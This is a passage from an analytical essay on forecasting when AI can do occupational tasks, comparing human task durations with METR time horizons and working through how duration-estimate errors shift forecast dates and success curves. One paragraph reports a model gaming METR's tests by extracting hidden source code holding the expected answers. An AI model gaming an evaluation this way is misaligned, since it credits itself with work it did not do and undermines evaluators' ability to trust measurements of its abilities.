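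This could happen even if the workers in the survey did not exaggerate. They judged substantial written assignments, while a contractor who tells O*NET that he pays wages every day may be counting each payment. It would be fairer to multiply the reported times by the frequencies that the survey's participants gave for such work, because each person would be describing the same kind of instance in both answers.

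The next table instead uses Bouquet and Sheffi's frequencies with rough guesses for the duration of each task.

| Task | Times per year | Guessed duration | Hours per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervise contracted employees | 471 | 3 hours | 1,414 |
| Employ foremen to deal with workers | 354 | 30 minutes | 177 |
| Pay wages | 343 | 1 hour | 343 |
| Provide food, water and sanitation | 287 | 30 minutes | 143 |
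| Recruit and hire workers | 246 | 1 hour | 246 |
| Furnish tools | 142 | 15 minutes | 36 |
| Direct and transport workers | 116 | 1 hour | 116 |
| Total | 1,960 | | 2,475 |

The total is 19%, or about 400 hours, more than a 2,080-hour year. This is not clear evidence against the guesses, because the total has a standard error of about 400 hours, based on Bouquet and Sheffi's standard errors for the frequencies and assuming that errors for different tasks are independent. Overlapping tasks may also inflate the total. For example, a contractor may supervise the crew while bringing water to the field, and the table counts that half hour twice.

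Shortening each spell of supervision from three hours to two would bring the total down to about 2,000 hours, which fits, but so would many other changes. The total is also almost no help in checking the times for small tasks. If furnishing tools took an hour each time instead of 15 minutes, the yearly total would rise by only 107 hours, well within the sampling error.

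## Forecasts that compare task durations with AI time horizons

Forecasters can use task durations to predict when AI systems will be able to do a piece of work. They assign each task a duration, project the AI time horizon forward and note when it passes that duration. If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, then for any task longer than the current horizon:

waiting time = doubling time × log₂(task duration ÷ current horizon)

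The table below applies this method to two of the credit assessments from the first section and to a year-long project. It starts from a 40-hour horizon, close to METR's latest figure, on November 20, 2026, and uses two doubling times that METR has reported. The horizon comes from software tasks, so the dates only illustrate the method.

| Task | Duration | Date if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Date if it doubles every 196 days |
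|---|---|---|---|
| Assess a medium loan | 3 hours | Already passed | Already passed |
| Assess a large corporate loan | 60 hours | January 2027 | March 2027 |
| Complete a year-long project | 2,000 hours | July 2028 | November 2029 |

Repeating the calculation for every task gives the percentage of tasks that the horizon has passed by each date. But these are 50% horizons, the task lengths at which a model succeeds about half the time on average, and success rates vary widely between tasks of similar length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

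Many employers would need a success rate much higher than 50%. When the best horizon was about an hour, Epoch AI wrote in an essay that the horizon for 80% success was only 15 minutes, and that the same curve implied less than a minute for 99%. If success rates still fall as steeply with task length, a 40-hour horizon at 50% success corresponds to 10 hours at 80% and 24 minutes at 99%. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, requiring 80% success would delay every forecast date by about 7 months, and requiring 99% by about two years. The 99% figures are very uncertain. METR does not report them because it would need many more short tasks to measure them, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

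### METR's latest horizons

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's newest measurements, published on November 20. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the AI time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

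| METR's measurement | System | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About 1 hour |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | About 40 hours |

Going from 1 hour to 40 in 20 months means doubling about every 3.8 months, close to the reported rate. Growth since 2019 has been slower on average. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it found a doubling time of 196 days over the whole period. The horizon grows tenfold in a year at the faster rate, compared with less than fourfold at the slower one.

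In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted an AI time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. By March, she considered that prediction much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

The longest horizons are also the least certain. In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. To find the task length at which a system succeeds half the time, researchers need both shorter and longer tasks, and METR had few tasks that the best systems could not do. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that range spans 13 months of progress.

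The November update added much longer tasks, which should help to locate the 50% point. But Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the human durations for these tasks, like those for some earlier ones, are estimates. The working-week figure therefore depends on how well people can estimate the length of work that nobody has timed.

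Cheating causes another problem. METR (2026) found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it counted runs in which the model exploited flaws in the test. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Counting such runs as successes credits the model with work it didn't do, but counting them as failures may understate its ability, because it might have solved some of the tasks honestly.

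### A forecast for remote work

In 2025, a team at a hackathon on the economics of AI used this procedure to forecast when AI could do the O*NET tasks that people can perform remotely. The team was interested in "sequential coherence", the ability to maintain quality over many steps. O*NET doesn't list the steps in a task, so the team used human working time as a rough proxy for the number of steps. This can mislead when a task takes a long time because its steps are slow rather than numerous.

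Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash estimated a lower and an upper limit for each task's duration, excluding waiting time. To calibrate it, the team estimated the durations of 100 tasks by hand, using data where possible, and changed the model and the prompt until the model's answers were close enough to the team's. Any tendency of the team to guess too high or too low therefore carries over to the model's estimates.

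About 80% of the tasks had estimates of eight hours or less, and few had estimates of more than a week. For 90% of tasks, the upper limit was at most ten times the lower one. Vague task statements had the widest ranges. For example, the model estimated that conducting research and publishing the findings would take between 40 hours and a year. The team describes this as a 216-fold difference, which implies a year of 8,640 hours, or 24 hours a day for 360 days. A working year is about a quarter of that. If the team converted days and weeks in the same way, its longer durations are three or four times too long.

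The team then assumed that METR's horizon would keep doubling every seven months. It expected fewer than 20% of remote tasks to be beyond the horizon by 2028 and almost none by 2030. It gives conflicting figures for 2026, putting nearly 20% of tasks within the horizon in one place and more than 60% in another.

The horizon has since grown much faster, reaching 40 hours by November 2026. If it had doubled every seven months from one hour in March 2025, it would have been about 7 hours by then and would not have reached 40 until April 2028. The horizon is already longer than the team's own durations for nearly all remote tasks.

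This does not mean that AI can do nearly all remote work. The team said its forecast would hold only if sequential coherence were the only obstacle, and there is good evidence of others. METR's November tests included tasks that require judgment. Models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Another obstacle is missing context, which Epoch AI illustrates with email. Writing a reply may take only minutes, but an AI system may not know what the sender discussed with the recipient last week or whether the recipient wants the job on offer.

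Horizons measured inside companies are far shorter than METR's. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80% success on real work at OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons inferred for the same models from a broader index of benchmarks. The inferred horizons are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam's comparisons imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

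The gap comes partly from the method, since Naam's benchmark figures are inferred, not measured. Real work can also include tasks that nobody could complete as requested. If 15% of tasks were impossible, even a perfect system would succeed only 85% of the time, and a system that also failed a few short tasks could have an 80% horizon of only minutes. Still, a gap this wide is a strong reason not to apply METR's horizon directly to a list of occupational tasks.

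The hackathon team also estimated that AI could automate work worth $3.72 trillion in the five occupation groups with the most remote tasks. The estimate assumes that 80% of the tasks account for 80% of the value, but the remaining tasks are the longest and could easily fill more than a fifth of working hours.

### Success rates in everyday use

Researchers can measure how success changes with task length in the work people bring to AI, rather than apply a time horizon from software tasks to other work. Appel and colleagues did this with their samples of Claude conversations and API requests, using Claude's own estimates of human time and its own judgments of success. The success rate fell to 50% for tasks of about 3.5 hours in API use, and the equivalent in chat was about 19 hours. The longest horizon METR had measured at the time was about five hours.

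The main reason for the difference is probably that chat users can correct Claude as it works. They can divide a long job into parts, check each answer and ask for changes, while a program that calls the API often gets one answer that nobody checks. As a simple model, suppose Claude makes a serious mistake in 7% of steps, and any uncorrected mistake ruins the task. Without help, its chance of success falls to 50% after about 10 steps. If a user catches four out of five mistakes, it falls to 50% after about 49 steps, five times as many. That would be enough to turn 3.5 hours into about 18.

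The chat figure therefore describes a person and an AI system working together. The API figure is more relevant to a company that wants to run a task without supervision.

People also choose which tasks to bring to Claude, which can make its success rate on long tasks look higher than it would be in a benchmark. Suppose a system can do 30 out of 100 ten-hour tasks. If users bring it 25 of those 30 and only 15 of the other 70, it will succeed on 63% of the tasks it receives. API customers also select tasks, but they send different kinds of work, so the gap between 3.5 and 19 hours can't be attributed to human help alone. Claude also estimated the task durations and judged whether each task succeeded, and errors in either could move the 50% points.

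### The MIT success curve

Mertens and colleagues used people instead of Claude to judge success. The workers in their survey rated answers from 41 models on a scale from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits. By that standard, the models succeeded 60% of the time. Success fell only slowly as tasks got longer:

log-odds of success = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(duration in minutes)

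The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If tasks of a given length have a 60% success rate, tasks ten times longer have a success rate about 6.6 percentage points lower.

The curve is so flat that the 50% time horizon is almost meaningless. According to the formula, the models' success rate falls to 50% at about 100 hours, near the upper end of the survey's durations. If an answer must match an average employee's work (a rating of 8 or more), the researchers' fitted curve crosses 50% at about 2.6 hours. Raising the standard by one point cuts the horizon by a factor of almost 40, although average success falls only from 60% to 50%.

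The same problem affects the doubling time. Using only the best models of each period, Mertens and colleagues found that the length of task a model could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. This is shorter than METR's 3.6 months but does not necessarily mean faster progress, because when success falls slowly with task length, a small rise in success corresponds to a large increase in task length. Success on tasks of about 1.5 hours rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If success fell four times as steeply with task length, the same improvement would give a doubling time of about 11 months. Mertens and colleagues recognise this and prefer to measure progress by success rates, which rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year.

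They also project those rates forward. The odds of success grew by a factor of about 1.4 each year. For a task of median length, the success rate was 57% in the second quarter of 2024 and would reach about 93% by the end of 2030 if the odds kept growing at that pace. Across tasks of different lengths, the projected success rate for 2030 is 88% to 97%. The projection is 85% to 96% for work of average quality and 78% to 91% for work better than an average employee's.

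Mertens and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit, because growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms may slow. The newest models in their study date from August 2025, so the projection is based on little more than a year of progress. It also covers only text-based tasks.

### Why METR's curve is steeper

Mertens and colleagues analysed the data from Kwa and colleagues' study of software tasks and found a slope of −1.08, four times as steep as their own. The next table shows what each slope would imply for a system that succeeds on 60% of 1.5-hour tasks.

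| Task duration | Success with the MIT slope | Success with the steeper slope |
|---|---|---|
| 9 minutes | 66% | 82% |
| 1.5 hours | 60% | 60% |
| 15 hours | 53% | 34% |
| 150 hours | 47% | 15% |

With the steeper slope, progress looks like what Mertens and colleagues call a crashing wave, in which systems go from mostly failing at tasks of a certain length to mostly succeeding within a short time. With the flatter slope, it looks like a rising tide, in which results on short and long tasks improve together. A forecaster who records the date when a horizon passes a task's length is assuming something closer to the wave. On a flat curve, the success rate may rise only from 49% to 51% on that date.

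The researchers considered several explanations for the difference. METR's data include tasks that take only seconds, on which AI almost always succeeds, while the survey has hardly any. But leaving out METR's shortest tasks changed its slope only to −0.99. Combining many models into one curve could have flattened the MIT result, but the curves for individual models were mostly no steeper. They also thought errors in the reported durations were an unlikely explanation, because the errors would have to be implausibly large.

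They think the kind of task may matter more. Software tasks often consist of steps that depend on one another, so one mistake can make the whole program fail. In their mathematical account, the curve is steeper when the number of dependent steps grows faster with task length. A long report may instead have many sections that succeed or fail separately, so a manager might accept it despite one weak paragraph.

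The subject of the work can't fully explain the gap, because the slope for the survey's computer and mathematical occupations was −0.29, almost the same as for all occupations together. Grading may explain some of the rest. METR can run a program to see whether it works, while the survey's participants read an answer of at most 700 words and decided whether a manager would accept it. They could accept a well-written plan for a week-long software project even if the software would fail.

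## How duration errors change the forecasts

A task's crossing date is the day on which a growing AI time horizon reaches its duration. Adding the waiting time to the start date gives:

crossing date = start date + doubling time × log₂(task duration ÷ starting horizon)

If the estimated duration is *k* times the true one, the ratio in brackets is also *k* times too large. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the error adds one term:

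error in crossing date = doubling time × log₂ *k*

An estimate that is too long makes the date too late, and one that is too short makes it too early.

| Error in duration | Error in doublings | Doubling time of 4 months | Doubling time of 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.5 | 0.6 | 2 months | 4 months |
| Factor of 2 | 1 | 4 months | 7 months |
| Factor of 4 | 2 | 8 months | 14 months |
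| Factor of 10 | 3.3 | 13 months | 23 months |

Mistaking a 50-hour task for a 100-hour one shifts the forecast date as much as mistaking a 500-hour task for a 1,000-hour one. A given error shifts the date by fewer months when AI improves faster.

The doubling time is also uncertain, and an error in it matters more for tasks further beyond the current horizon. If the horizon is 40 hours, a 60-hour task is only 0.6 doublings away, so changing the doubling time from four months to seven delays the forecast date by less than two months. A 2,000-hour project is 5.6 doublings away, and the same change delays it by 17 months. For tasks just beyond the current horizon, an error in the duration can therefore matter much more than an error in the doubling time.

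The formula assumes that every doubling of the horizon takes equally long. Nguyen and Fithian found that this assumption fails between 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty for AI barely rises with human time. In their analysis, moving from a 4-minute horizon to a 15-minute one may be a very small step, so a fourfold error in that range would hardly matter. Above 30 minutes, an error of a given ratio matters about the same at any task length, at least up to the longest tasks in their data.

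A bias shared by every task shifts all the crossing dates, compression brings them closer together, and random error scatters them.

### A bias shared by every task

If every duration on a list is twice as long as it should be and the doubling time is four months, every forecast date will be four months late, but the order of the tasks and the gaps between their dates will be correct. A bias like this could explain the overfull working days that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues got from a language model's direct estimates.

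The formula uses only the ratio of duration to horizon, so a bias in the durations doesn't change the forecast if the human times behind the horizon share it. But METR timed people who were new to each project, while surveys of occupations usually ask people who know the job. If a forecaster compares an experienced worker's time with a horizon based on newcomers' times, the task looks too short and the forecast date is too early.

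The contractors timed by Kwa and colleagues took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers. With a four-month doubling time, a mismatch that large would make forecast dates 9 to 17 months too early. The true effect is probably much smaller for long tasks. If unfamiliarity mainly adds an hour or so of orientation, a 60-hour task would take 61 hours, and its forecast date would move by three days.

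In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how several kinds of error in METR's human times affect the horizons. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people raised or lowered the horizons by a factor of 2.3, which would shift crossing dates by about five months at a four-month doubling time. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, which would bring crossing dates forward by one to two months. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

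Doubling times are stable because an error that multiplies every human time by the same factor cancels out. If every estimate of human time is double the true value, every horizon is doubled too, and the time between doublings stays the same. A forecaster can therefore know the rate of progress quite well and still be unsure where the horizon is today.

This protection is weaker if the bias affects only long tasks. In a note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) argues that random noise in the human times has little effect on the trend. It adds that even errors related to task length would not change the doubling time much, because the longest tasks take about 10,000 times as long as the shortest. But most of the longer tasks have no timed human attempts, so a shared error in their estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

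If long tasks take half as long as estimated, the latest horizon, measured in November 2026, should be 20 hours instead of 40, and the doubling time since March 2025 rises from 3.8 months to 4.6. The same correction would barely affect the trend since 2019. Kwa and colleagues put the horizon of GPT-2, a model from that year, at 2 seconds, so the horizon has doubled about 16 times since then. Removing one of those doublings raises the average doubling time by only 7%.

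### Compression

Compressed estimates are too long for tasks shorter than some duration *c* and too short for longer ones. A simple description is:

log(estimated duration ÷ *c*) = *b* × log(true duration ÷ *c*)

where *b* is between 0 and 1. The gaps between crossing dates shrink by the same factor *b*. With *b* at 0.5, tasks whose true durations span a 100-fold range appear to span a tenfold one. At a four-month doubling time, the horizon needs 27 months to pass through the true range but only 13 to pass through the estimated one.

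The next table shows three tasks with *c* at 600 hours and a current horizon of 40 hours.

| True duration | Estimated duration | True wait | Estimated wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 hours | 190 hours | 2 months | 9 months |
| 600 hours | 600 hours | 16 months | 16 months |
| 6,000 hours | 1,900 hours | 29 months | 22 months |

The forecast gets the middle date right, but it predicts little change for nine months and then puts the dates for all three tasks within about a year. An employer relying on it would have too little warning about the shortest task.

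In practice, *c* is likely to be much lower than 600 hours. If estimates are right for tasks near the MIT survey's median of 2.75 hours, compression makes almost every task beyond a 40-hour horizon look too short. With *b* at 0.5, a 250-hour task would get an estimate of 26 hours. The forecast would show that the horizon had already passed this task, although the true wait is nearly 11 months. For tasks beyond the current horizon, this compression biases forecasts towards early dates, and the bias grows with the length of the task.

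This is a particular concern for estimates from language models, but a tendency to overestimate, like the one Anthropic found in Claude, would have the opposite effect. Together, they could move a long task's forecast date earlier or later.

Compression in the benchmark's human times would have a different effect. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger people attempted METR's harder tasks. If they did, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with the times for easier ones. A compressed benchmark scale makes horizons seem to grow too slowly, because:

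measured doubling time = true doubling time ÷ *b*

With *b* at 0.8, a true doubling time of four months would appear as five. If occupational durations were compressed with the same *b* and *c*, the two errors would cancel and every crossing date would be right. More generally, any distortion that keeps tasks in order of duration leaves crossing dates unchanged if it applies equally to the tasks and to the horizon.

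### Random error in dates and totals

In an analysis of its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) found that about 80% of its researchers' estimates of task length were within a factor of 4 of the recorded time. On the natural log scale, the errors had a standard deviation of 1.05, compared with 0.78 for one person's timed attempt. A factor of 4 is two doublings, so the 80% range for a single crossing date is 8 months either way if the doubling time is four months, and 14 months either way if it is seven months.

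Averaging over many tasks makes the typical date more accurate, but it does not correct the estimated number of tasks beyond the horizon. Random errors make some short tasks look longer and some long ones look shorter. Because short tasks are far more common, these errors move more tasks above a high cutoff than below it.

The MIT survey shows how large this effect could be. If its reported durations follow a lognormal distribution, with a standard deviation of 1.53 in log durations, about 4% of tasks take longer than 40 hours. If the reports contain random errors as large as those of METR's researchers, the true standard deviation is √(1.53² − 1.05²), or about 1.11, and only 0.8% of tasks take that long. A forecaster using the reported durations would then count about five times as many tasks beyond a 40-hour horizon as there really are. With a horizon that doubles every four months, the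 forecaster would also expect it to take 23 months to cross the middle 80% of tasks, instead of 16.

Random error in the benchmark's task lengths also affects the horizons. The longest estimates in any noisy collection are likely to be too high, so a system that solves a task labelled 20 hours may have done only 10 hours' worth of work. METR tried to correct for this using SIMEX ("simulate and extrapolate"). It added different amounts of extra noise to the task lengths, refitted the horizons on 200 simulated datasets for each amount, and extended the trend backwards to estimate the horizon without noise.

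Correcting for noise in the duration estimates reduced Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. If horizons double every four months, starting from the lower figure would delay every crossing date by 2.6 months. But the correction is very uncertain. METR could not rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60% for the best systems, and the estimates changed by only 6% in a version of the model that gave every AI system the same slope. The noise made little difference to the 50% horizons of systems before Claude Opus 4.5, so it may have made recent progress look faster than it was.

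### Why random error flattens a success curve

Suppose the log-odds of AI success depend on the logarithm of a task's true duration, *x*:

log-odds of success = *α* + *β* × *x*

The researcher sees only the reported value *w* = *x* + *u*, where *u* is a random error that averages zero and is unrelated to *x* or to whether the AI succeeds. Tasks reported as taking 40 hours will include more 20-hour tasks with doubled estimates than 80-hour tasks with halved ones, because 20-hour tasks are more common. The AI will therefore succeed on them more often than on tasks that really take 40 hours. It will succeed less often on tasks reported as very short than on tasks that really are that short.

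If *x* and *u* both follow bell curves, the average true value among tasks with the same report is:

average *x* = *μ* + *λ* × (*w* − *μ*)

where *μ* is the overall average and

*λ* = Var(*x*) ÷ (Var(*x*) + Var(*u*))

Substituting this into the success curve gives a slope of *λ* × *β* instead of *β*, a flattening called attenuation. If a quarter of the variance in reported durations is real and the rest is error, the fitted curve is about a quarter as steep as the true one. The result is approximate for success rates, because the log-odds of an average probability do not exactly equal the average log-odds.

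A flattened curve also distorts horizons for higher success rates. In METR's model, the 80% horizon is:

80% horizon = 50% horizon × (1/4)^(1 ÷ slope)

The slope here is positive and uses natural logarithms. With a slope of 1, a 40-hour horizon at 50% success gives 10 hours at 80%. If the true slope were 1.5 and random error had reduced it to 1, the true 80% horizon would be 16 hours. With a four-month doubling time, the forecast dates for 80% success would then be 2.7 months too late.

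Compression instead steepens the fitted curve. If reports are compressed by half and contain no random error, the curve is twice as steep as the true one. The slope alone therefore does not show how accurate the durations are.

### Could errors explain the flat MIT curve?

Mertens and colleagues tested whether errors in workers' time reports could explain why the slope in their survey was only −0.27, compared with −1.08 for software tasks. Starting from a true slope of −1.08, they added random error to the durations of their 60,845 ratings, fitted the curve again and repeated this 1,000 times for each size of error. The slope flattened to −0.27 only when half of the durations were off by a factor of more than 5.5. They considered errors that large implausible, but did not rule out that reporting errors had flattened the slope somewhat.

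The test appears to treat the reported durations as true before adding any noise. The published percentiles allow a check of this. The middle 80% of reports run from 0.5 to 25 hours, a range of 3.91 on the natural log scale. The middle 80% of a bell curve spans 2.56 standard deviations, so the standard deviation is 1.53 and the variance is 2.33. Reducing the slope from −1.08 to −0.27 requires *λ* to be about 0.25.

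If the reports are free of error, Var(*x*) is 2.33 and Var(*u*) must be three times as large, or 6.99. The errors then have a standard deviation of 2.64. Half of the values in a bell curve lie more than 0.674 standard deviations from the centre, so the median error is:

exp(0.674 × 2.64) ≈ 5.9

This is already close to the published figure. A standard approximation for averaging probabilities instead of log-odds brings it closer:

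fitted slope ≈ *λβ* ÷ √(1 + 0.346 × *β*² × *v*)

where *v* is the variance of true durations among tasks with the same reported duration, measured in base-10 logarithms like the slope. With this adjustment, the required median error is 5.5, exactly the result that Mertens and colleagues published. This is strong evidence that their test used the reported durations as if they were true.

But errors that large could not be present in the survey. A median error of 5.5-fold implies that the errors have a standard deviation of 2.5 in natural-log units, while the reported durations have a standard deviation of only 1.53. Adding such errors to the reported durations in a simulation would widen the range of the middle 80% of tasks from 50-fold to about 2,000-fold.

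The relevant question is how much of the existing spread would have to be error. In that case, the true variance and the error variance must add up to 2.33. For *λ* to be 0.25, the true variance must be 0.58 and the error variance 1.75. The errors then have a standard deviation of 1.32, and the median error is:

exp(0.674 × 1.32) ≈ 2.4

The spread is 2.6 when calculated from the survey's mean and median instead of its percentiles. A median error of about 2.5, less than half the published figure, would then be enough. This assumes that durations and errors are roughly lognormal, that the errors are independent of the true durations and of the ratings, and that the reports are not compressed.

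The table shows what different errors would imply, using the spread from the percentiles.

| Median error in reports | Share of variance that is real | True slope | True range of the middle 80% of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | −0.27 | 50-fold |
| Factor of 1.5 | 84% | −0.32 | 36-fold |
| Factor of 2 | 55% | −0.49 | 18-fold |
| Factor of 2.44 | 25% | −1.08 | 7-fold |

METR's researchers had a median error of about 2 when they estimated task lengths. The MIT participants were also judging written tasks they had not done, so errors of that size are plausible. With such errors, the true slope would be about −0.5, nearly twice as steep as the reported slope but less than half as steep as the slope for software.

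A median error of 2.44 is only slightly larger, but the last column gives a reason to doubt it. With that much error, the true durations of the middle 80% of tasks, from restaurant checks to engineering plans, would span only a sevenfold range. Differences between job families alone seem to account for that much variation. If each rating is assigned its job family's average duration, the logarithms of those averages have a variance of about 0.6, slightly more than the 0.58 that this error would leave for all true differences. Tasks in the same family would then all have the same true duration. The comparison is rough, because a few very long reports can raise a family's average, but random error is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

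Another result is consistent with some attenuation. When Mertens and colleagues compared tasks only within the same occupation, the slope flattened from −0.24 to −0.17, with demographic controls in both cases. Comparing tasks within occupations removes many of the real differences in duration but leaves the errors in individual reports, so random error should flatten the slope further. The slope could also flatten if occupations with long tasks have work that is harder for AI.

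The independence assumption is also questionable, because the same person reported the time and rated the AI's answers. The curve would look steeper than it is if careful workers gave longer times and harsher ratings, and flatter if workers who gave longer times rated more generously. Having one group estimate the times and another rate the answers would remove this problem.

### How the slope changes the doubling time

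A flattened slope also makes time horizons seem to grow faster. To measure progress, Mertens and colleagues add each model's release date to the curve:

log-odds of success = *α* + *δ* × release date in years + *β* × log₁₀(duration)

The coefficient *δ* is the yearly gain in log-odds at a fixed duration. Doubling the duration lowers the log-odds by log₁₀(2) × |*β*|. Newer models make up that loss after log₁₀(2) × |*β*| ÷ *δ* years, so:

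doubling time in months = 12 × log₁₀(2) × |*β*| ÷ *δ*

For the best models of each period, the slope is −0.308 and the yearly gain is 0.411. The doubling time is therefore 12 × 0.301 × 0.308 ÷ 0.411, or 2.7 months, which matches the published result.

Random errors in duration reduce |*β*| but have almost no effect on *δ*, because release dates are known and newer models did not systematically receive tasks with larger reporting errors. The estimated doubling time therefore shrinks in proportion to |*β*|. If the median error is a factor of 2 and the durations for these models are spread like those in the full survey, correcting for the error raises the doubling time from 2.7 months to about 5. If the median error is a factor of 2.44, it rises to about 11 months. If reported durations were unrelated to AI success, *β* and the estimated doubling time would both be zero, however slowly AI improved.

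Success at a fixed duration avoids this problem. If the success rate is *p*, it rises each year by approximately:

yearly gain in success rate = *δ* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

At a success rate of 60%, this gives 0.411 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 10 percentage points a year. The slope does not appear in the formula. Random errors mix tasks of different true lengths, but if newer models improve on all of them by similar amounts, their average success rises at nearly the same rate. This supports Mertens and colleagues' preference for success rates over doubling times as a measure of progress.

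The slope still matters for predicting the success rate on a particular task, but a forecaster does not always need to correct it. If a new task comes from a similar mix of work and its duration is reported in the same way, the flattened curve gives the right success rate on average, because it already allows for the typical error in such reports. But that curve and the 2.7-month doubling time would be wrong for tasks that someone has timed accurately. A reported doubling of duration corresponds to less than a true doubling, so the forecast would show the horizon passing these tasks too soon.

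### One task with a range of dates

To see how these errors affect a single forecast, suppose a credit analyst estimates that assessing a large corporate borrower takes 60 hours. If the estimate has no known bias and is as accurate as those of METR's researchers, its 80% range is 15 to 240 hours. The next table starts from a 50% horizon of 40 hours and an 80% horizon of 10 hours on November 20, 2026, and assumes that both apply to credit work.

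| True duration | 50% success, doubling every 4 months | 50% success, doubling every 7 months | 80% success, doubling every 4 months | 80% success, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 hours | Already passed | Already passed | January 2027 | March 2027 |
| 60 hours | January 2027 | March 2027 | September 2027 | May 2028 |
| 240 hours | September 2027 | May 2028 | May 2028 | July 2029 |

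The range of dates for 80% success is 16 months wide with a four-month doubling time and 28 months wide with a seven-month doubling time. Even with the four-month doubling time, the range runs from January 2027 to May 2028, although the calculation starts from a single figure of 60 hours.

A shared bias would shift the whole range of dates. If the analyst already knew the borrower, and a newcomer would need 90 hours, every date would be two months later with the quicker trend and four months later with the slower one. The range would also be wider if the analyst had only a general O*NET statement to judge, rather than the full instructions that METR's researchers could read for each task.

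Timing the work would narrow the range considerably. If four analysts each completed the same assessment and their times varied as much as those of the people METR timed, the geometric mean of their times would have an 80% range of about 36 to 99 hours. With a four-month doubling time, the date for 80% success would then fall between July and December 2027.
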